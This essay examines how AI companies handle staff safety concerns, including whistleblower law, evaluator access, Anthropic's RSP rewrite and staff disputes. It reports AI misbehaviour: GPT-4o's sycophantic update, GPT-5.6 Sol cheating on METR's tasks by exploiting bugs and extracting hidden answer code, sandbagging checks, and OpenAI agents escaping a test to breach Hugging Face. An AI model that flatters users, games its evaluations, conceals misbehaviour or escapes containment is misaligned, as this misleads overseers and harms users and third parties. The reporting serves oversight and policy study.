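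In its December 2025 policy, Anthropic promises monitoring and both internal and external reviews. AIWI calls it the first frontier AI company to promise this publicly, but had no details of what Anthropic would measure. The promise does not include publishing the results.

Other companies have been less receptive. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, said one company, which he did not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the group's campaign. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not respond when Transformer asked whether they would publish AI whistleblowing policies. Executives have a legitimate worry that staff might release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. A published policy can address this by carefully defining which disclosures are protected, without revealing any technology.

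### Where safety staff sit

Most concerns never reach a reporting channel, so it also matters who manages the people doing safety work. In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one leader. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, citing Wired, reports that chief research officer Mark Chen told staff the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving.

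Chen argued that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a release. Both effects are plausible. Safety staff who work alongside researchers may notice a problem while it is still easy to fix. But a leader responsible for both research and safety has to settle conflicts between them herself, whereas two separate leaders who disagree have to take the matter to their boss. Thiokol's head of engineering faced a similar conflict before Challenger's launch.

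In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. On August 18, an OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

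TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) prints the denial above the original story and acknowledges that TNW should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. In both accounts, senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for particular risks. The accounts differ on whether what remains is still a Preparedness team.

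Dividing the work could hide the overall risk even if every specialist does it well. Suppose that OpenAI would delay a model with more than a 10% chance of causing serious harm, and that three specialists each find a 4% chance in their own area. Each estimate is well below 10%, but if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5%. Someone has to combine the estimates, and Jain could do that under the arrangement OpenAI describes.

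TNW also mentions a good argument against one central team. Warnings can pile up there without anyone acting on them, while the people closest to the models leave risk to somebody else. TNW also notes that in August, after the reorganisation, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because of the model's cyber capabilities, so the new structure did not prevent caution in that case.

Whether raising a concern changes anything depends largely on who can stop a launch. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, the accident board recommended an independent engineering authority. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, which collected evidence only up to June 3, found nothing so independent at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. It recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override the Safety Advisory Group, and describes Google DeepMind as unclear about which body can halt a deployment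 without executive leadership. An evaluator at either company could therefore convince the right experts and still not delay a launch.

### What US law protects

The Institute for Law & AI considers California Labor Code section 1102.5 the most important existing protection for staff at the leading AI companies, because most of these companies are headquartered in the state. It forbids employers to retaliate against someone for reporting a violation of any law or regulation, either to the government or inside the company. It also forbids internal policies that prevent whistleblowing. Under whistleblower laws, someone who suffers retaliation can typically sue or complain to an agency, and may receive compensation or get their job back.

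The main gap in legal protection is for warnings about dangers that break no law. The institute gives the example of tests showing that users can, with a little effort, get a model to provide very effective help with making biological weapons. If the company releases the model anyway and no law forbids the release, section 1102.5 does not protect a tester who warns the government.

California partly filled this gap with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), the act applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Stricter rules apply to large developers, a category that depends on annual revenue.

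SB 53 protects certain reports of catastrophic risk even when nobody has broken the law, but the threshold is high. The Institute for Law & AI analysed an earlier draft, which required a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 100 people, or of causing at least $1 billion in damage. The harm also had to result from one of four causes, such as a cyberattack or a loss of control over the model. The enacted law lowered the number of people to 50. An evaluator doesn't have to prove that a disaster will happen, but a report of a serious privacy leak would probably not qualify.

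SB 53 also protects a narrower group of staff than SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed, would have. Its protections apply to "covered employees", whose jobs include dealing with critical safety risks. An engineer who discovers a fault while doing unrelated work may therefore be unsure whether the law protects her. OpenAI's policy opens its anonymous channel to everyone, and AIWI thinks this may mean the company treats all employees as covered.

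SB 53 also deals with futility, because a company has to tell people what is happening to their reports. AIWI lists several duties that OpenAI's January 2026 policy did not explicitly include:

- monthly updates for the person who reported the concern;
- quarterly reports on whistleblowing to officers and directors;
- an annual notice telling employees about their rights; and
- a separate route for reports about senior leaders.

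AIWI accepts that OpenAI may do these things without mentioning them in the policy. The quarterly reports may matter most to an evaluator, because directors can learn from them about a concern that executives would prefer to settle themselves.

Anthropic's arrangements are harder to follow because it has both a Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers SB 53 and other legal requirements, and a voluntary RSP. Skipping a test that only the RSP requires may not break the law, but skipping one in the compliance framework might. An evaluator who reports a skipped RSP-only test could therefore have less legal protection, even if the test is just as important.

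Some existing laws use a broader standard. Illinois protects any employee who believes in good faith that her employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. That wording could cover a dangerous model without requiring a minimum number of deaths. But an evaluator who saw a 20% chance that a model was dangerous might still be unsure whether her evidence was specific enough.

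Federal law has no equivalent for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with some bipartisan support, but Congress had not passed it by late January 2026. Staff can sometimes use laws on financial misconduct, but the Supreme Court has ruled that the anti-retaliation provisions of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, protect only people who have reported to the SEC. An engineer who follows her employer's advice to report internally first could therefore lack that protection.

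Confidentiality agreements can discourage people from raising concerns even when the law is on their side. A court may refuse to enforce an agreement against a whistleblower, but she can't be sure of this when deciding whether to speak, and she may be unable to afford a long case. The Institute for Law & AI therefore asks lawmakers to consider a rule that agreements waiving whistleblower protections can't be enforced. OpenAI's 2024 exit terms drew lawmakers' attention to the problem, because departing staff who didn't sign risked losing their vested shares.

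### European law and the code of practice

The European Union's Whistleblowing Directive of 2019 protects people who report possible breaches of EU law, including the AI Act. It covers more people than California's SB 53. OpenAI's appendix for the EU lists former employees, job applicants, contractors, subcontractors, suppliers and people who help someone to report, among others. A data annotator employed by an outside supplier could therefore have protection that she might lack in California. In November 2025 the EU launched a secure tool for reporting concerns about AI.

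European law can also protect someone who goes to the press. According to OpenAI's appendix, the protection may apply if they have already reported the concern and nobody acted in time, or if they reasonably believe that the public faces imminent or manifest danger. It may also apply if they reasonably believe that going to an authority would expose them to retaliation or that someone would destroy the evidence. An evaluator with an ambiguous test result would struggle to show imminent danger, but they could still report a possible breach to an authority.

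The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code to help companies comply with the AI Act, deals more directly with psychological safety. One of its measures calls for companies to promote a healthy risk culture. The code's example of evidence for this is anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel comfortable raising concerns about the most serious risks and know which channels to use.

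Directors would learn more from these surveys than from a count of reports but, like other staff surveys, they may miss the most frightened staff. Publishing the response rate would at least show how many people did not answer. The company could also ask whether the last concern each person raised changed anything, to test whether staff think speaking up is pointless as well as whether they are afraid to do it.

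## How model reviews record uncertainty

Even when staff freely raise a doubt, their company can give it little weight. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened with a ChatGPT update.

### What the testers felt and the metrics missed

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

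The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Before the release, automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing it with the old one, and those users seemed to like it. Expert testers on the staff talked to the model, a step the company informally called a "vibe check", and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while.

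OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and its research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, was not yet part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. The people making the decision therefore had to weigh favourable metrics against a few testers' impressions. They decided to launch, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

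Nothing in the account suggests that the testers were afraid to speak. Their doubt carried less weight than measurements that were poor at detecting this fault. Suppose that 10% of updates have a serious behavioural fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of faulty updates and 10% of sound ones. If users like 80% of sound updates but only 10% of faulty ones, a good A/B result outweighs the testers' unease, and an update with both has about an 8% chance of being faulty. But if users like 90% of faulty updates because they enjoy flattery, a good result offers no reassurance, and the chance is about 43%. Both figures treat the A/B test and the testers' impressions as independent evidence. Before relying on a good result, a launch team should ask whether the test would have gone badly if the fault were real.

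OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to the launch process, planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and promised to explain known limitations when announcing smaller updates.

These changes should make a vague doubt more likely to affect a launch. But OpenAI didn't say how many uneasy testers would be enough to stop a launch, or how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine. It could find out by asking each tester, before every launch, for the probability that the company will withdraw the update within a month, then scoring the forecasts.

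The company wrote this account of its own mistake and published it a week after the release. Like a blameless postmortem, it doesn't name anyone responsible. Other causes may have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who said the update had launched with a system message (a standing instruction to the model) that had unintended effects.

### When a company can't rule out danger

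More testing doesn't always resolve uncertainty about a model's risks. In February 2026, in a post introducing version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the evidence remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

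When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway. This put the burden of proof on the people who thought the model was safe, the reverse of what happened before Challenger's launch.

"Cannot rule out" is as vague as "possible". After using the phrase for several models in a row, staff may stop noticing whether they mean a 2% chance of danger or a 60% one, so adding a probability range would help.

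Precaution is also easier when safeguards are less burdensome. Anthropic was able to introduce its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, alone and without an unreasonable burden. Suppose a missed danger would do 100 units of harm and the safeguards that prevent it impose a burden of 1 unit. A 5% chance of danger then easily justifies them. If the burden is 20 units, because the safeguards would halt work for months, a 5% chance no longer justifies them but a 25% chance does. Staff then have a reason to argue for whichever estimate gives the decision they want.

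Anthropic had hoped to use each threshold to press rivals and governments to act. It found that its caution did little to persuade them, because its own uncertainty weakened its case.

### A survey of sixteen staff

When a model passes nearly every test, the tests can't show how close it is to a higher threshold. A developer can instead ask people who use the model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 has a section on an "internal model use survey", and for Claude Opus 4.6 the company used such a survey as its main evidence about one threshold.

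METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined a survey of 16 Anthropic staff in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). A Risk Report is Anthropic's assessment of the overall danger from its models. The company used the survey as evidence that Opus 4.6 could not automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The most important question was whether the model could replace such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring answer available was that this was unlikely, defined as a chance below 50%.

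Five of the 16 initially gave other answers. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The Risk Report then stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR considered the report's statement inaccurate and suggested writing that one participant had not directly answered and that the other 15, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report and dropped this objection from an updated version of its review. METR (2026) published both versions on May 8.

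The answer options hid a bigger uncertainty. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and Anthropic could have made the same reassuring statement. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

Following up only some answers can also bias a survey, even if nobody applies pressure. Suppose four of 16 people misread a question, and two answer too high and two too low, so that their errors cancel out in the total. If the company then contacts only those who gave high answers, it corrects two errors but leaves the other two, and the total becomes too low. METR received only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations, but had no reason to think the company had pressed people hard. It rated this as a minor issue.

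METR also thought the survey's framing might have influenced respondents. The title mentioned the threshold, the introduction described the survey as one of the main inputs for ruling it in or out, and the table with the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR doubted that respondents were well calibrated, based on its own randomised trial of how AI affects developers' productivity. It was especially sceptical that people who had spent little time with a model could judge the most it might do with better tools.

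Other critics worried more about social pressure. thezvi's blog post on the system card, *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who did not expect the model to be dangerous but agreed with Peter Wildeford that the evidence looked "flimsy". Ó hÉigeartaigh noted that only 11 of the 16 had given a strong signal at first, and that groupthink and social pressure could affect such a survey.

To its credit, Anthropic disclosed the five dissenting answers in the system card and warned that it expected such assessments to become "substantially more ambiguous". A survey is a sensible way to collect what daily users of a model have noticed, but it would be more informative if companies published everyone's first answers next to the revised ones.

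METR assessed five of the Risk Report's main claims. It agreed with four and was uncertain about the fifth, though it found significant problems with the reasoning behind three. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests and months of public use without a credible report that the model could automate a risky field of science. If METR had relied only on the evidence in the original report, it would probably have disagreed.

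### Three values for one measurement

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how to report a result that depends on a judgement (METR, 2026). METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. But the model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task did not allow. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

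| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A model's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the evaluator treats cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three fairly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three out of six) if the evaluator leaves out the cheating attempts. Leaving out such attempts also gave METR no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which helps explain the upper limit of more than five years of full-time work.

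METR did not consider any of the three values robust. Publishing only the 11.3-hour figure would have followed its usual method but misled readers. Two evaluators who each reported a single number could also seem to disagree about the model when they disagreed only about how to score cheating.

METR still judged, from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. It did not believe that the model met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. Because METR gave its reasons, a reader who distrusts OpenAI's scores knows how much of the conclusion to discount.

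METR's interpretation of the misbehaviour is more debatable. It found the cheating and concealment somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported such problems and so would probably notice worse ones. It added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Fewer incidents could indeed mean either better behaviour or better concealment, although a sceptic could object to treating misbehaviour as reassuring and its absence as alarming. METR said that a test before release could not distinguish between the two explanations, because an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

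### What a review leaves out

If a report doesn't mention a danger, readers may assume that somebody looked for it. Evaluators can prevent this by listing what they did not test. METR said its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol focused more on what the model could do than on alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended. In its review of Anthropic's Risk Report, METR said it had not reviewed the sections on chemical and biological weapons or judged whether Anthropic was right to keep some of the evidence private.

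Readers also need to know when a developer's control over publication limits a review. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood that they would check only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions or tone after their review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Anthropic had a general right to veto METR's review of its Risk Report but did not use it.

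METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR states in one sentence that, except where noted, the companies had no further redacted information that was important to its conclusions. Without that sentence, readers could not tell whether the published evidence was most of what METR had relied on or a small part of it.

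Stating a check's sample size also helps readers work out what it could miss. A second post by thezvi quotes the Opus 4.6 system card on sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grade a random sample of 1,000 test transcripts for signs of sandbagging and related behaviour, and described this check as "lightweight". If it found no cases in 1,000, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, or higher if the grading model overlooked some.

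No list can include a gap that nobody has noticed. Anthropic's second Risk Report, published in August 2026, disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous content. According to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page report, the gap led the company to revise its rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, because it had been too confident in the earlier rating.

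The same blogger noticed that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence, because the model had saturated the company's best tests. A reader who compared only the ratings in successive reports would have missed this change, because a rating of "low" describes the size of the risk without showing how sure the company is of that estimate.

### The 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy

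Companies can overstate their promises as well as their evidence. Before February 2026, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if necessary. Version 3.0 removed that language. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but now presents some stronger ones, such as security that could stop a government from stealing a model, as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also introduced regular Risk Reports and a nonbinding roadmap of safety goals.

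The old promise was always weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to reduce its safeguards if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund say that many people thought the commitment was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. A company can mislead people by leaving a flattering misunderstanding uncorrected, even if every sentence in its policy is accurate.

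Anthropic argues that the old policy discouraged honesty inside the company, because declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Under the new policy, an evaluator who thinks a model has become dangerous can say so without setting off a pause. In the earlier calculation, this lowers c, the downside to her of speaking up, but it may also lower r, the chance that speaking up changes anything.

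Williams and Freund describe three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise, paused when necessary and fallen behind its rivals. It could have kept the promise and used the footnote, which would have tempted it to argue that each model added little risk. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option because they think openness about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow.

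Williams and Freund think the weaker promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, even though the company admits that it is weaker. Breaking the old promise would have attracted public scrutiny, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning to others. They expect a weaker reaction to a Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but justifies deployment anyway. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adopting the new disclosures. They first reacted negatively to the rewrite but became more positive, mainly because of the roadmap and the Risk Reports.

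Ambiguous thresholds are a poor argument for dropping the pause, because someone who can't tell whether a model is dangerous could just as easily decide to wait. Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of meeting the higher requirements alone. Its case depends mostly on that difficulty. A pause might not reduce the danger if it only let less careful companies take the lead, but that is a judgement about competitors that no test of a model can confirm.

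The rewrite also replaced the threshold that Anthropic had surveyed 16 staff about. The company now looks for a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018–2024, into one year, rather than one that could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. This addresses one of METR's objections to the survey, that AI could greatly speed up research without completely replacing researchers. But an acceleration is easiest to measure after it has begun, so staff will still have to forecast whether the next model could cause one.

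Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact from its Risk Reports. Its policy requires outside review of the redactions only when the model is extremely capable and Anthropic considers the report significantly redacted. The company does share the unredacted reports with staff who have regular clearance, so an evaluator can check whether the public version keeps her caveat. This helps outsiders only if she feels able to object when the caveat is missing.

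The August report is an early test of the new policy. Anthropic raised two of its four risk ratings, which suggests that it was willing to record bad news, but neither rose above "low". Nobody yet knows what it would publish if it judged a risk "unacceptable". thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, could have requested an outside review of the report but had not. METR still published reviews of two of the report's sections, on October 20 and November 5.

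### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators usually test a model shortly before its release, when they can learn little about its training or its use inside the company. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for evaluators who could publish their main findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets*, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications as recently as October 5 because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

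Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on October 15, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16, including Apollo Research, which will examine whether OpenAI's models might covertly work against their developers' intentions. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. METR's terms come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and Apollo's come from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and thezvi.

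| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly the same as Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Evidence on four agreed claims, for agreed models and periods |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information that raises technical, security or intellectual property problems |
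| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto | OpenAI can redact evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| If they disagree about redactions | METR can question them publicly | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

The agreements differ most in what evaluators can learn from staff. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. An engineer with a half-formed doubt could mention it to a METR researcher without filing a report. At OpenAI, Apollo can suggest candidates to speak to, but it can speak only to authorised employees the company selects. Apollo must also send any follow-up on confidential information through the company, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará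 investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

Suppose that five of 100 employees have noticed a problem, and that Apollo interviews ten of the 100. If it chose them at random, it would have about a 42% chance of meeting at least one of the five. If OpenAI chooses people who know the official tests well and explain them clearly, the chance could be much lower, even if nobody is trying to hide anything.

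Apollo also can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, and Apollo can disclose when the company refuses to confirm something. But if an engineer tells Apollo about a skipped test, Apollo can publish that only if her employer confirms it or the records show it. A day before the Anthropic agreement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Privacy would make the conversation safer for the engineer, but Apollo would still need confirmation before publishing what she said.

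Access at both companies varies by evaluator. Anthropic is creating three levels, with METR at the highest. SecureBio, a non-profit, is at the lowest, where evaluators need Anthropic's permission to publish. It is reviewing the August Risk Report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. At OpenAI, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models using rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but it had proposed a broader survey. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models mainly for OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement thezvi compares to contract work.

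OpenAI says the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Critics instead judge them against chief executive Sam Altman's promise that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. thezvi welcomes the four projects but argues that they fall well short of that promise, and three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed share that view. The evaluators have no access to Slack, where staff discuss their work, and none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies.

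A company can influence how certain a report sounds even when researchers have a right to publish it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, citing Reuters, says that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the incident, although the researchers maintained that the main conclusions stayed the same. The engineers who assessed the damage to the space shuttle Columbia likewise included the crucial numbers on their slide but put them at the bottom.

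Transluce, the fourth organisation, will first spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, covering how test results inform release decisions. That work could show whether a tester who says a model feels "slightly off" has more influence now than in April 2025.

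## Disputes inside AI companies, 2020 to 2026

When a company and its staff can't settle a disagreement in private, outsiders may learn of it from a resignation, a dismissal or an open letter. What they learn is usually incomplete, because companies seldom discuss individual employees and confidentiality agreements can restrict what former employees say.

### Timnit Gebru and Google, 2020

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team and wanted to publish a paper on the risks of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. She submitted it through Google's usual internal research review. According to AIWI's collection of whistleblowing cases, her manager approved the paper, but executives then blocked it. Gebru objected, and by early December she had left the company.

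Gebru said that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that she had set conditions for staying and that Google had accepted her resignation rather than meet them. He also said the paper ignored relevant research. About 7,000 people signed an open letter supporting her, Congress made a formal inquiry, and Google reorganised its AI ethics work.

Outsiders can't tell whether the executives would have blocked an equally incomplete paper that was favourable to the technology. A manager may ask an author to withdraw a paper because they think it overstates its case or because they find it embarrassing. A company could make these motives easier to tell apart by sending disputed papers to outside reviewers who don't know where the authors work.

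### OpenAI's exit terms and the "right to warn", 2024

Between February and May 2024, eight people known for their concern about AI safety left OpenAI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on how to control very capable AI, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His team was short of computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it neared artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most work.

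OpenAI required departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep the shares they had already earned, which made it expensive to explain why they had left. Kokotajlo refused to sign, and AIWI estimates that this put about $2 million at risk, or 85% of his family's net worth. AIWI also cites an estimate, from a post on the forum LessWrong, that such agreements had bound more than 500 former employees.

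Kokotajlo made his refusal public in the spring. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. OpenAI told former staff that it would release them from the clause in most cases, and The Information, a technology news site, reports that the policy is gone. Altman's defence may be accurate, but the threat could still have kept people quiet, because OpenAI would have had no reason to take shares from anyone who signed to keep them.

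In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate OpenAI's staff agreements, according to Finansavisen's *Varsku fra AI-ansatte* (2024). They alleged that the agreements illegally discouraged staff from warning regulators and made them give up their federal right to a whistleblower's reward. The commission would not say whether it had received a complaint.

A group of current and former staff had meanwhile asked for a broader change. The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) describes their open letter, published on June 4 and known as the "right to warn" letter. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* counts thirteen signatories and describes them all as former OpenAI employees, but two of the people AIWI names came from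 Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- A company should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or withhold vested pay from people who criticise it.
- It should give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- It should support open criticism and let staff raise concerns about risks in public, provided that they protect trade secrets.
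- It should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI replied that staff could already use an anonymous hotline, and in October it published its policy on raising concerns. AIWI thinks Kokotajlo's case influenced later whistleblower laws but acknowledges that nobody has traced a direct link.

All four principles reduce the harm a person risks by speaking up (c in the earlier calculation), but none requires a company to act on what it hears. The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept, because someone has to decide when the other processes have failed. An employee who made that decision would be judging her own case, and the principle would protect nobody if the company made it. An independent organisation could decide, but the employee would have to be free to show it the confidential information.

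### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator, 2024

Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, found that the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, could produce violent and sexualised pictures, and he reported this internally. By his account, Microsoft referred him to OpenAI, which made the underlying model, and Microsoft's lawyers later told him to delete a LinkedIn post asking OpenAI to withdraw that model. He then wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and to the Senate. Microsoft said it had proper internal channels for such reports and was committed to addressing employees' concerns.

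According to AIWI, Microsoft never took the product off the market but has since updated some of its safety features, and OpenAI publicly acknowledged the problem. AIWI still listed Jones as a Microsoft employee in March 2026, so going public did not end his career there. It is unclear whether Microsoft would have made the same changes without the publicity.

When one company sells a product built on another's model, each can regard a fault as the other's responsibility. This resembles the bystander effect, but between companies. They could remove this excuse by agreeing which of them must respond to each kind of report.

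### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack, 2026

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the company's newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees say OpenAI added no security measures in response. The New York Times saw the messages, and its story appears in DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

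OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" in improving security. OpenAI did not mention the warnings when it answered a letter from Congressman Greg Casar on August 31, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026).

The two employees' warnings look accurate in hindsight, but outsiders don't know what monitoring they wanted or how many other warnings the executives received that came to nothing. OpenAI has since said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. That supports the employees' general point, but OpenAI built the monitors after the attack, and one replay doesn't show how often they would raise a false alarm.

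These employees warned the people in charge, so fear did not keep them silent. The executives they wrote to controlled the schedule and chose to keep it, as the argument from power would predict. If the employees had written "there is a 10% chance that a model breaks out of a test this summer", the executives would have had to decide whether saving a few weeks was worth that risk, and their decision would have been easier to judge afterwards.

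Before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, OpenAI employees told managers and the board that too many people could see the company's source code, according to UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*. Some concluded that management cared more about competing with Google and Anthropic than about security. In August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of the engineers in one division to security work. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive projects separate and under strict controls.

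### "Pacing the Frontier" and a resignation at Anthropic, 2026

In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They called for an international effort to slow the development of the most advanced AI so that safety research could keep up. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI and that Wang coined the term "pacing".

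Signing as part of a large group is safer than objecting alone. If a company was willing to punish at most five people, each signatory would face a 50% chance of punishment in a group of ten, but about 1.3% in a group of 394. The letter was also easier to sign than a memo opposing next week's release, because staff were objecting to the industry's pace and not to a colleague's decision.
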